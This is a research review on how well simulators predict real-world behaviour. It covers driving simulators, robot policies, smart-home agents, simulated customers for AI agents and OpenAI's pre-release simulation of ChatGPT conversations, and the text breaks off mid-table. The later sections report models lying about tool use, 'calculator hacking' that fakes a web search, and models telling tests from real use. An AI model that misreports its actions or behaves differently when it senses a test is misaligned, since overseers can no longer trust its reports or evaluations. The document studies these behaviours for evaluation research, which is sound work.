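The US Federal Highway Administration's *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research* (2015) compared whole simulators and also varied two groups of cues, motion and visual detail. The agency wanted to help road engineers choose a simulator. Its researchers built virtual copies of roundabouts in Maryland and Arizona and of the road into a small town in Iowa, then tested 167 people on four simulators. Three could move, and the researchers used them with the motion on and off. The fourth, the miniSim, was a cheap portable model with three flat screens. Everyone drove the route twice, with a different amount of visual detail each time.

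Motion had no statistically significant effect on behaviour, while visual detail had a moderate effect that varied considerably. On the road into the Iowa town, where the speed limit was 40 km/h, miniSim drivers went about 8 km/h slower with the more detailed scene. In most other cases the change was modest. The motion result does not contradict the studies in which motion improved steering and braking, because this route seldom subjected drivers to strong forces, so switching off the platform removed little that they would have felt in a real car.

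The road data were much sparser than the simulator data. They came from published reports of ordinary traffic, which gave speeds at a few widely spaced points and no lane positions. Average speeds in the simulators were generally similar to those on the road, but the errors did not follow one pattern. In the Federal Highway Administration's own simulator, people drove too slowly below about 50 km/h and too fast above it. At the Maryland roundabout, miniSim drivers went almost 16 km/h faster than drivers in the other simulators. Speeds also varied more in the simulators than on the road. The agency suggests that drivers had a poorer sense of speed in the simulators and relied more on the speedometer. The tunnel experiment found no such extra reliance in VTI's simulator. Covering the speedometer in these four simulators would have tested the idea directly.

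A fixed offset could not correct such errors, so the team developed a separate correction for each simulator. One version used a model of how drivers choose their speed in a bend. The researchers estimated the model's settings from simulator driving and proposed to rescale them by the ratio of their road values to their simulator values. But they had too few road measurements to estimate the road values well. The correction also needs testing on roads not used to make it. If extra scenery slows people by 8 km/h in one simulator and hardly at all in another, a correction made with one level of scenic detail may fail with another.

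Without a matching test on the road, the study can't show whether real surroundings slow drivers as much as simulated ones did. An older experiment suggests the effect may be smaller on the road. Blana reports that Riemersma and colleagues (1990) tested measures to slow traffic entering a Dutch village, including a gateway of yellow poles and a change in the colour of the asphalt. Speeds fell further in the Daimler-Benz simulator than in the village. But the simulator drivers were German, while those in the village were mostly Dutch, and the researchers told some simulator drivers to relax and others to hurry. Any of these differences might account for the larger effect in the simulator.

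Participants' opinions did not produce a single ranking of the American simulators either. Participants rated the Federal Highway Administration's own simulator lowest for overall feel but highest for seeing the road and reading signs, the tasks the agency had built it for. The agency concluded that the idea of one overall level of fidelity is misleading. It also concluded that simulators with high physical fidelity had high behavioural fidelity, but four simulators that differed in many ways are weak evidence for a general rule.

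### Whether validity carries over to other tasks

The 44 comparisons that Wynne and colleagues reviewed do not support such a rule. Researchers at TU Darmstadt, a German technical university, similarly found in a project from 2012 to 2016 that extending a simulator's features did not necessarily help and could reduce its validity.

About half of those 44 comparisons achieved some form of validity, but we can't take that as the chance that the next simulator study will be right, because the comparisons covered different measures, from average speed to the number of driving errors, and used different versions of "real-world" driving. Wynne and colleagues call for fuller reporting of the simulator, the simulated road and the statistics. Without it, readers can't tell why one study succeeded and another failed.

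Blana examined whether more expensive simulators matched the road better, and found relative validity at every level of cost. She also found about the same mixture of good relative and poor absolute agreement in the twelve newer studies as in five early ones that used much cruder equipment. She thought there was too little evidence to say that moving simulators were better than fixed ones. The later Daimler results partly change that conclusion, since the moving simulators matched lane-keeping and headway on the road much more closely than the fixed ones did. They had no such clear advantage in reproducing the differences between tasks.

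Even a single simulator's past results may not predict how valid it will be in its next use. Researchers at TNO found absolute validity for drivers' route choices in response to electronic signs, but only relative validity for speed on narrow roads and in bends. In Hogema's lane-change test, steering corrections and drivers' ratings of difficulty showed relative validity, but the number of cones the drivers knocked over did not. Blana concluded that validity results at TNO did not generalise and could support only similar studies using the same measures.

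This makes sense, because choosing a route depends mainly on reading a sign and weighing up a delay, while taking a bend depends on judging speed. However, TNO kept modifying its simulator between studies, and those changes may explain some of the inconsistency. The Daimler study avoids that problem because it used the same moving simulators and the same drivers for both measures. Lane wandering was within about 10 per cent of its value on the road, while variation in headway was about 50 per cent too high.

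Himmels and colleagues were similarly cautious about the BMW study of partly automated driving. Its results seemed to depend on the quality of the motion system, so they were unsure whether simpler simulators would produce the same results. They were also unsure whether the results would hold for other levels of automation, or for the same automation in other surroundings. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization publishes a manual specifying what a flight simulator must reproduce for each kind of use, but researchers who use driving simulators rarely refer to any such standard.

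## Robots and smart homes tested in simulation and in reality

Robot studies avoid several problems of driving studies. A researcher can run the same control program in a real room and in a simulated copy of it, as often as the budget allows. The program does not get simulator sickness, and it does not improve with practice unless it keeps learning during the test. Changing a robot's visual input is also much safer than blindfolding a driver. Robotics would therefore be a good field for changing the same cue in both settings, but most researchers have compared overall scores instead. A few have come close to a matched ablation.

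### Finding a way across a room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room to make a simulated copy. They tested nine navigation programs on a small wheeled robot in the real room, with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, and repeated the same routes in the copy, for 405 runs in each setting. They calculated Pearson's correlation, r, between the programs' real and simulated scores. If the two sets of scores are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

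With the settings of a public competition held in 2019, the correlation r between success rates in the simulator and in reality was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs did very well in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. The simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, and the programs had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped when it touched something. With sliding switched off, r rose to 0.844 for success rates, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a second score that also rewards short routes.

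This is like switching a driving simulator's platform on and off, because only the simulator changed. Kadian and colleagues also tried 22 combinations of sliding and simulated motor noise and kept the one that best matched their real runs, so the final correlations probably overstate a little how well the simulator matches reality. The best combination had no motor noise, although real motors are noisy. The researchers took this as a sign that their noise model was wrong.

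Their results also allow a closer look at one cue, because the programs used different sensors. Three had a depth camera, which measures how far away things are. Three had only a colour camera, and three used a colour camera plus software that estimated depth from the picture. Averaging the published scores for each group, on the scale from 0 to 1 that rewards short routes, gives:

| Information about depth | Real robot | Simulator, sliding off | Simulator, sliding on |
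|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Estimated from the colour picture | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

On the real robot, estimating depth raised the score by 0.13. In the improved simulator it made no difference, and the high correlation (r = 0.875) would not have prompted anyone to look for this discrepancy. A developer who trusted that simulator might have discarded a useful component. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of estimating depth, because each program learned to navigate with its own sensor, and with three programs in each group, some of the gap may be chance.

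### Robot arms and changes of scene

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, made the same kind of comparison for robot arms. In robotics, a policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick coke can", into movements. The researchers used SIMPLER, their set of simulated copies of two common laboratory setups, to test policies trained on real robots. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. To match the camera images, they put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm.

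They measured agreement with r and with a new statistic, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, a researcher finds the other policies that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and notes the largest difference in real-world score between it and any of them. The statistic is the average of these differences, so zero means that the simulation ranked every pair correctly.

Across three kinds of task for one of the robots, r averaged 0.924 and the rank violation 0.056. Both figures look excellent, but they can coexist with a ranking that is wrong where it matters most. These are the success rates of the four best policies at picking up a can:

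| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |

The simulation ranked the top three policies in the reverse of their real-world order. The rank violation was still only 0.031 because their real scores were close together, and 75 real trials each are too few to tell which was best. Across all six policies, the correlation (r) was 0.976, largely because two of them did very poorly in both simulation and reality. Without those two, r falls to 0.62.

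Li and colleagues came closer to a matched ablation when they changed the scene. They took two versions of the RT-1 policy, one of which had trained on artificially altered images to make it more robust, and varied the background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position. They then compared the changes in simulated success with real changes from an earlier study by Xie and colleagues (2023). The figures are percentage points:

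| Change | Ordinary training, simulated | Ordinary training, real | Altered images, simulated | Altered images, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

For the policy with ordinary training, the simulation ranked all five changes correctly, with a correlation of r = 0.831. But a new table texture harmed performance more than two and a half times as much in reality as in the simulation. The simulated results would also mislead anyone deciding how to train a robot, because training on altered images cut the effect of texture from 38.9 points to 16.7 in reality but slightly increased it in the simulation.

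The comparison is inexact because the simulated textures and camera positions only resembled those in the earlier study, and the tasks may have differed too. Li and colleagues also write that real success fell by an average of 4 per cent with plain new table colours and 25 per cent with patterned ones, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger figure of 38.9. The table gives only the size of each change, not its direction. In Li and colleagues' detailed simulation results, new lighting raised the ordinary policy's success in both tasks, so a "match" on lighting could be a rise in simulation and a fall in reality.

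Their best test of a single cue began in the simulator, where a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm and RT-1-X was less so. The researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3 per cent to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76 to 52 per cent. They concluded that the simulation had correctly predicted which policy was more sensitive. That holds for the losses relative to each policy's starting rate, but in percentage points they were similar, at 29 and 24, and Octo-Base could not have fallen any further. Still, making the prediction first and testing it afterwards is more convincing than finding agreement in data already collected.

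SIMPLER also shows that correcting only some cues can make a simulator worse, much as the braking model from Nissan predicts for motion and vision. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but the original simulated arm, and fell to 0.050 when the background, drawer and arm all matched the real ones.

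### Newer simulators and learned video

Since 2025, researchers have begun to replace hand-built simulators with video models, which don't require anyone to model each object's shape and weight. A video model starts from a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, and generates the video that the robot's cameras would record. The robot's policy uses that video to plan the next movements, and the cycle repeats.

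Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google's Veo model this way and checked it with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. To make the same changes in both settings, they edited a photograph of a table to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then recreated each edited scene as closely as they could with real objects.

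For the best policy, the video model predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials agreed closely, with a rank violation of 0.06 and an r of 0.86. This r is more informative than most because it compares conditions for a single policy. Subtracting that policy's normal score from every result would not change r, so it measures how well the simulated changes correlate with the real ones.

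The correlation doesn't show that they are the same size, however, and it seems to rest on only four changes. With four pairs of unrelated scores, an r at least this far from zero occurs about 14 per cent of the time. The video model also predicted lower success than the robots achieved, so its predictions had less room to fall when a change did harm. When the task involved an unfamiliar object, every policy did badly, so the researchers could hardly tell them apart.

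The researchers also used the video model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when they staged the scenes with props. This shows that the model can predict real dangers, but not how many it misses, because the researchers recreated scenes in which it had predicted danger.

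Video models can also get cause and effect wrong. Veo sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the robot was handling something else. In *WorldGym* (2025), a video model imitating an ordinary simulator showed a stove turning red before the robot had switched it on. A policy that used the colour to decide whether to turn the knob would get a false cue, even if the picture looked realistic. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats visual quality as insufficient and also requires the video to respond faithfully to the robot's actions and match real outcomes.

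Which cue matters most also depends on the policy. Distracting objects did little harm to the Gemini policy. But *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tested policies on real robots, found that they did more harm than any other change, and that lighting did the least. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a cue's real-world effect on one policy will be the same for another. *RoboSnap* (2026) is a good model for the real-world half of such an experiment. It changed one thing at a time and kept each change the same across trials, for example by moving the object about 10 cm, turning off the room light or covering the table with the same cloth.

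### What a correlation of scores can hide

Most of the newer studies still report correlations between overall scores. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an r of 0.96 between its simulated results and the results of 752 real attempts to pick up objects. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, collected data that could support a much stricter test. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, with three policies, seven tasks and five changes to the scene or the object. They found strong correlations overall and under each change separately. But they correlated the scores achieved under a change, not the difference that the change made. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that three policies try a task with and without a toy on the table:

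| Policy | Real, no toy | Real, toy | Simulated, no toy | Simulated, toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The toy lowers every policy's score by 10 points in reality and raises it by 10 points in the simulation. The correlation across all six pairs of scores is still 0.92, because the policies differ from one another by up to 60 points, much more than the toy changes their scores. Looking at each condition separately hides the error even more, because r is then exactly 1 both with and without the toy, and the simulation ranks the policies perfectly. A researcher would notice that the simulation reversed the toy's effect only by subtracting each policy's score without the toy from its score with the toy, in each setting.

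There is no sign that REALM has an error this bad, and its simulated and real scores are nearly equal, which limits how wrong the average effects can be. But the researchers could easily have compared the real and simulated changes directly. They later ranked 15 changes by how much they affected simulated performance, using a measure that ignores whether performance rose or fell. Moving the camera sometimes improved simulated performance, and their paired trials could help show whether it would do the same for a real robot.

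Correlations can also stay high when the simulated physics is wrong. Li and colleagues varied the weight of the simulated can from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. Such changes altered success rates by up to 15 per cent, but r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. They reasonably conclude that SIMPLER can rank policies without exact physical measurements. A high r is therefore no evidence that the simulated can weighs the right amount, or that a policy would respond correctly to a heavier one.

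### When is a light off?

The researchers in all these studies take for granted what counts as success. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a simulation can match or fail to match the same real event depending on what the researcher measures, and when. They studied smart homes, where an AI agent switches lights and other devices by sending commands to control software. They ran matching trials in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights.

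In the main set of 240 trials, the commands followed a fixed plan, so any difference would come from the home, not the agent. A smaller set used a live AI agent that chose its own actions. All of these trials passed in the simulator on all four measures below. The table shows how many then failed in the real home.

| Test of success | Fixed plan, 240 trials | Live agent, 32 trials |
|---|---|---|
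| The software shows the change as soon as the command returns | 240 | 32 |
| The software shows the right state at a chosen moment soon afterwards | 20 | 4 |
| The camera sees the right state at that moment | 42 | 12 |
| The light ends up in the right state | 0 | 0 |

The 42 failures that the camera caught were all brief. They happened when a light was supposed to go off, and only in checks made up to a quarter of a second after the command. A researcher who waited for the lights to settle would therefore have judged the simulator perfect, while one who checked as soon as the command returned would have judged it useless. A correlation cannot be calculated here because every simulated trial had the same result.

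Changing the delay before the check is much like changing a cue in both settings. The delay made no difference in the simulator, but a short delay caused failures in the real home. Such failures hardly matter with a light, which is why the researchers used one. They could matter more with a heater, if an agent checked too early and acted on a false report.

A camera can also be wrong, so Zhan and colleagues tested it before each session. Its readings with a light on and with the light off had to differ by much more than their normal flicker. Dusk, midday sun and darkness all caused some sessions to fail this test, and the researchers excluded those sessions instead of counting the missing evidence as agreement.

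They then asked whether they could predict which passes would fail. From nine earlier sessions they calculated a failure rate for each combination of success test, direction (on or off) and chain of devices. If k of n passes had failed in the real home, they set the risk at

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

so that a combination with no failures so far still had a small risk. For 42 failures in 240 trials, this gives 42.5 / 241, or about 18 per cent. They fixed this risk profile in advance and tested it on eleven new sessions, with 132 trials in all, in which a door sensor triggered a lamp. The earlier sessions had not tested that combination with physical devices.

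They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0.

| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Later 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass has a 1% risk of failing | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by chain of devices and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
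| Fixed risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the forecast in the second row in all eleven sessions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because all eleven sessions took place in one home, and six of the later eight produced the same sequence of twelve results, which makes them closer to repeats than to independent tests. The passes came from the real control software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the sessions tested a smaller step than the one from simulator to home. In seven of the later eight sessions, when the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains, looking up each device's past delays worked better than the profile. For a home whose conditions don't change, measuring the actual devices seems to be the best method.

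Zhan and colleagues also compared two simulators, one of them SimuHome, on 160 of the trials. One simulator's clock moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not judge the 40 trials with the shortest delay. On the other 120, the simulators always agreed, but both passed 21 trials in which the camera showed the light in the wrong state. As with the two driving simulators that Groeger and Murphy tested, agreement between the simulators was weak evidence that they matched reality.

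The researchers also ran 200 trials in an office and a second home, and found no failures in the software's reports or the devices' final states, though the cameras could not time events precisely enough to check for brief failures. The control software in these buildings changed its report only after the device confirmed the change. The same pass in simulation can therefore be reliable in one building but not in another, depending on how the devices report what they have done.

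### Self-driving cars

Zhan and colleagues name a study of self-driving cars by Fremont and colleagues (2020) as the closest precedent for their work. Fremont and colleagues compared individual scenarios in simulation and on a test track, instead of comparing average scores. Testing the same scenario both ways is expensive, and it cannot be done for the most important scenarios, in which someone might die.

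Some researchers therefore check one simulation against another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of r = 0.89 between a quick test and a slower simulator across 83 driving programs. This correlation shows that the quick test can save computing time, but it does not measure agreement with real driving.

Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, drove a real car on a closed track and inserted virtual pedestrians and obstacles into its camera images as it moved. The brakes, tyres and road were real, but no real pedestrians were at risk. They tested two driving programs, one built from separate modules for detection, prediction and planning, and one that had learned to brake by imitating people. When a virtual pedestrian walked into the road in plain view, the modular program hit them in 12.5 per cent of runs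 and the imitation-trained program in 87.5 per cent. When something hid the pedestrian at first, the modular program hit them in 96 per cent of runs and the imitation-trained program in 58 per cent.

This method can also isolate a single cue, the appearance of the hazard. Shen and colleagues placed real and virtual people and objects in the same poses to measure how much the images differed and how much that affected what the driving software detected and did. Because the car and the track stay the same, any consistent difference in braking should come from the inserted image. This is much harder to establish when the whole road is simulated.

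## Software agents compared with real users and real use

The user is often the hardest part of the real world to simulate for agents that work through text. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for an invented shop and airline, a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. In 2026, two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customer with real people and kept the agent, tasks and grading the same.

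### Real people in place of simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They divided the participants by country, dialect and age into nine groups, most with about 40 members. Each participant brought four tasks to the shop's agent. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for both the agent and the simulated customer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers, calculated at six levels of task difficulty.

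| Customers | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) | Customer turns with a question | Polite customer turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – | 18.8% | 39.2% |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 | 10.0% | 19.7% |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | 8.9% | 21.4% |
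| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | 4.3% | 18.7% |

The agent did worst with speakers of African American Vernacular English, especially those aged 55 and over. It succeeded 33.4 per cent of the time with this older group, compared with 52.1 per cent with speakers of Standard American English of the same age. The differences between countries were not significant.

The simulated customer's 50 per cent partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran all 115 shop tasks five times with the simulated customer, then picked three tasks that the agent had never completed, three that it had completed once, and so on up to five times. With American participants, the success rate was 30.8 per cent on the tasks where the simulated rate was zero, and 39.0 per cent on those where it was 60 per cent.

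The first gap may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. An agent that completes a task 30 per cent of the time will still fail it five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time. Running the simulated customer again on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap this effect explained. The second gap is harder to explain that way, but its simulated figure comes from only 15 runs.

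An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 tasks with different models as the customer, its success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changes the customer model could therefore mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

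In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 Americans and 31 simulated customers attempt the same 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, and succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time with the easiest simulated customers. When they compared groups of people with one another, they found a calibration error of about 8 points, so some of the error in any such study comes from chance and differences between people.

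Zhou and colleagues may have understated the gap, because they kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected six that a researcher would have kept. If it tended to reject vague or awkward people, the remaining participants resembled simulated customers more than the public does. People in both studies were also acting out tasks that weren't their own, with no money at stake.

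Participants often disagreed with the program's grading. They thought that 71 per cent of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had partly or completely failed.

### Politeness and questions as cues

Simulated customers in the study by Seshadri and colleagues were polite, and asked questions, about twice as often as real customers. Simulated customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues also tended to give all their details at once. When one participant was asked for a name and postcode, they typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". A simulated customer with the same task replied in full sentences and explained that it had forgotten the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

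The agent may use these habits as cues. To test this for politeness, a researcher could delete words such as "please" and "thank you" from the messages of both real and simulated customers before the agent sees them. If the agent's success then fell only with simulated customers, their politeness would be part of what makes the test too easy. But the deletion would change about twice as many turns in the simulated conversations, so the effect could be twice as large there even if the agent responded to each polite phrase in the same way. The researcher would therefore need to report the effect per polite turn as well as the total.

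Customers' questions are harder to remove, because the agent's answer may contain something the customer needs later. The researcher would have to tell both human and simulated customers not to ask questions, then check that they complied. This would test whether simulated customers succeed partly by asking the agent for information missing from their instructions.

Seshadri and colleagues ran half of the politeness experiment by telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation, then rerunning the 18 tasks. The success rate fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The researchers conclude that estimates of difficulty depend on how the simulated customer behaves.

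The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers did not rerun the original prompt. Two sets of five runs will give different numbers of successes about 75 per cent of the time if the agent completes a task half the time, and about 54 per cent of the time if it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. Chance alone could therefore have changed the results on about 11 tasks. Success appears to have fallen from 45 in 90 runs to 42. When the researchers instead gave the simulated customer an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and a home city, the success rate was 55.6, 51.1 and 47.8 per cent respectively, although the conversations contained no obvious cultural references.

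Limiting politeness brought the simulation closer to speakers of African American Vernacular English (by 4.9 points of calibration error) and to Indian and Kenyan participants, but moved it slightly further from speakers of Standard American English and from Nigerians. Anything that lowered simulated success would tend to bring the simulation closer to the groups with which the agent did worse, so the closer match doesn't show that the less polite customer behaved more like the first three groups. The two American dialect groups were almost equally polite, so politeness can't explain the 11-point difference in the agent's success with them.

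A full matched ablation would need many more conversations than the roughly 1,400 real ones that Seshadri and colleagues collected in total. With success rates near 50 per cent, a margin of 5 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of passing, the earlier formula gives about 3,400 conversations in each of the four conditions. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number, but the experiment would probably still be expensive.

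A prompt that makes one of a simulated user's habits more realistic can make others less so. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The prompt changed several habits at once, so it is unclear which change caused this.

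*PersonaForge* (2026) removed parts of a simulated user's description one at a time. Removing the personality, the human flaws or the behaviour settings had little effect. But when the description no longer included background that the user initially kept hidden, simulated users put everything into their first message. Whether users hold back details would be a useful cue to test with people, since a researcher can easily tell participants to state all their details at the start or to wait until the agent asks.

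Another approach is to train the simulated user on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which AI assistants performed much worse with such users. The survey takes this as evidence that cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. But a simulated customer who is harder to help isn't necessarily more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested one of these models, UserLM-8B, and also found that assistants succeeded less often with it than with people. They think this was because the model was bad at following complicated role-playing instructions, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

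A simulated user can respond to a change in the right direction but too strongly. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared people's first and last attempts at tasks in interactive worlds with attempts by simulated novices and experts. People's success rate rose from 50.0 per cent on the first attempt to 79.3 per cent on the last, while that of simulated users rose from 25.0 per cent for novices to 100 per cent for experts. The two effects have the same direction, which meets the looser definition of relative validity, but the simulated effect is 75 points and the human one 29. The comparison is inexact because people with some practice are not necessarily experts.

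Researchers may not notice a faulty simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced faults into simulated users, then tried four existing sets of checks on them. None of the four detected a user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than it gave the others, although this fault changed the agents' scores and ranking.

### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

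A developer that has stored real conversations can use them instead of simulating a user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates of unwanted behaviour with those from the simulation.

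To judge relative validity, the change of condition is the switch from one model to the next. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real, GPT-5.2 | Real, GPT-5.4 | Simulated, GPT-5.2 | Simulated, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 14.3 | 25.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 |
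| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 100.3 | 92.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 |

The simulation predicted the fall in violent wrongdoing almost exactly. It predicted that hateful content would increase by 11 cases per 100,000, but the actual increase was 21. It got the direction wrong for sexual content and harassment, which changed relatively little.

Across three releases and nine kinds of prohibited content, the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave, did so in 16. Williams and colleagues emphasise the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of these and the usual tests in 7. The simulation is clearly better at predicting the direction of large changes, but nobody knows before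 a release which changes will be large. It got one large change wrong, predicting that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2 when it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

This is fairly good evidence of relative validity in the looser sense. The evidence for absolute validity is more mixed. Forecast and real rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but, as with the robot studies, much of that comes from differences unrelated to the prediction. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with real rates, calculated from the published figures, is r ≈ 0.88 for the forecast and r ≈ 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

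Williams and colleagues preregistered a statistical comparison between the simulation and that "no change" assumption. The simulation did not beat the assumption (p = 0.66), though it came closer to the real outcome for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but they improved the method after the model's release. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected errors in the data for the two baselines, and they report that both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

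The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the causes of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This kept the model and conversations the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, which was the main source of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since fixed.

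The method's clearest advantage is that its simulated conversations do not look like tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations. It gave the same label to at least 98.9 per cent of every group of conventional tests.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Few people were using ChatGPT as an agent in 2023, so the conversations contain little of that work.

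### What replay loses when the agent acts differently

Regenerating one reply works well in a chat because the user has not yet responded to it. But an agent may run hundreds of commands before it replies, and each result depends on files and services that a written record does not contain. Giving an unreleased model access to the real files and services could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

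Williams and colleagues tried to solve this using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the result of each command. The researchers gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. They then asked a second model to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. The realism win rate, the share of pairs in which it wrongly chose the simulated session, rose from 11.6 per cent without these aids to 49.5 per cent with all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

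That measures face validity, as judged by a machine that the researchers had also used to tune the simulator. Better evidence comes from repeating GPT-5.4's real sessions in the simulator with the same model, which produced unwanted behaviour at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded session stops being useful. A small and a larger language model each tried to fix faults in real software. Gonuguntla went back to a point 30 or 70 per cent of the way through each session, rebuilt the files by rerunning the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, with 99.99 per cent of commands returning the same success or error code as before. The table shows the share of the remaining recorded actions that the new run repeated before it first did something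 different.

| Who continued | From 30% of the way | From 70% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, after itself | 27% | 63% |
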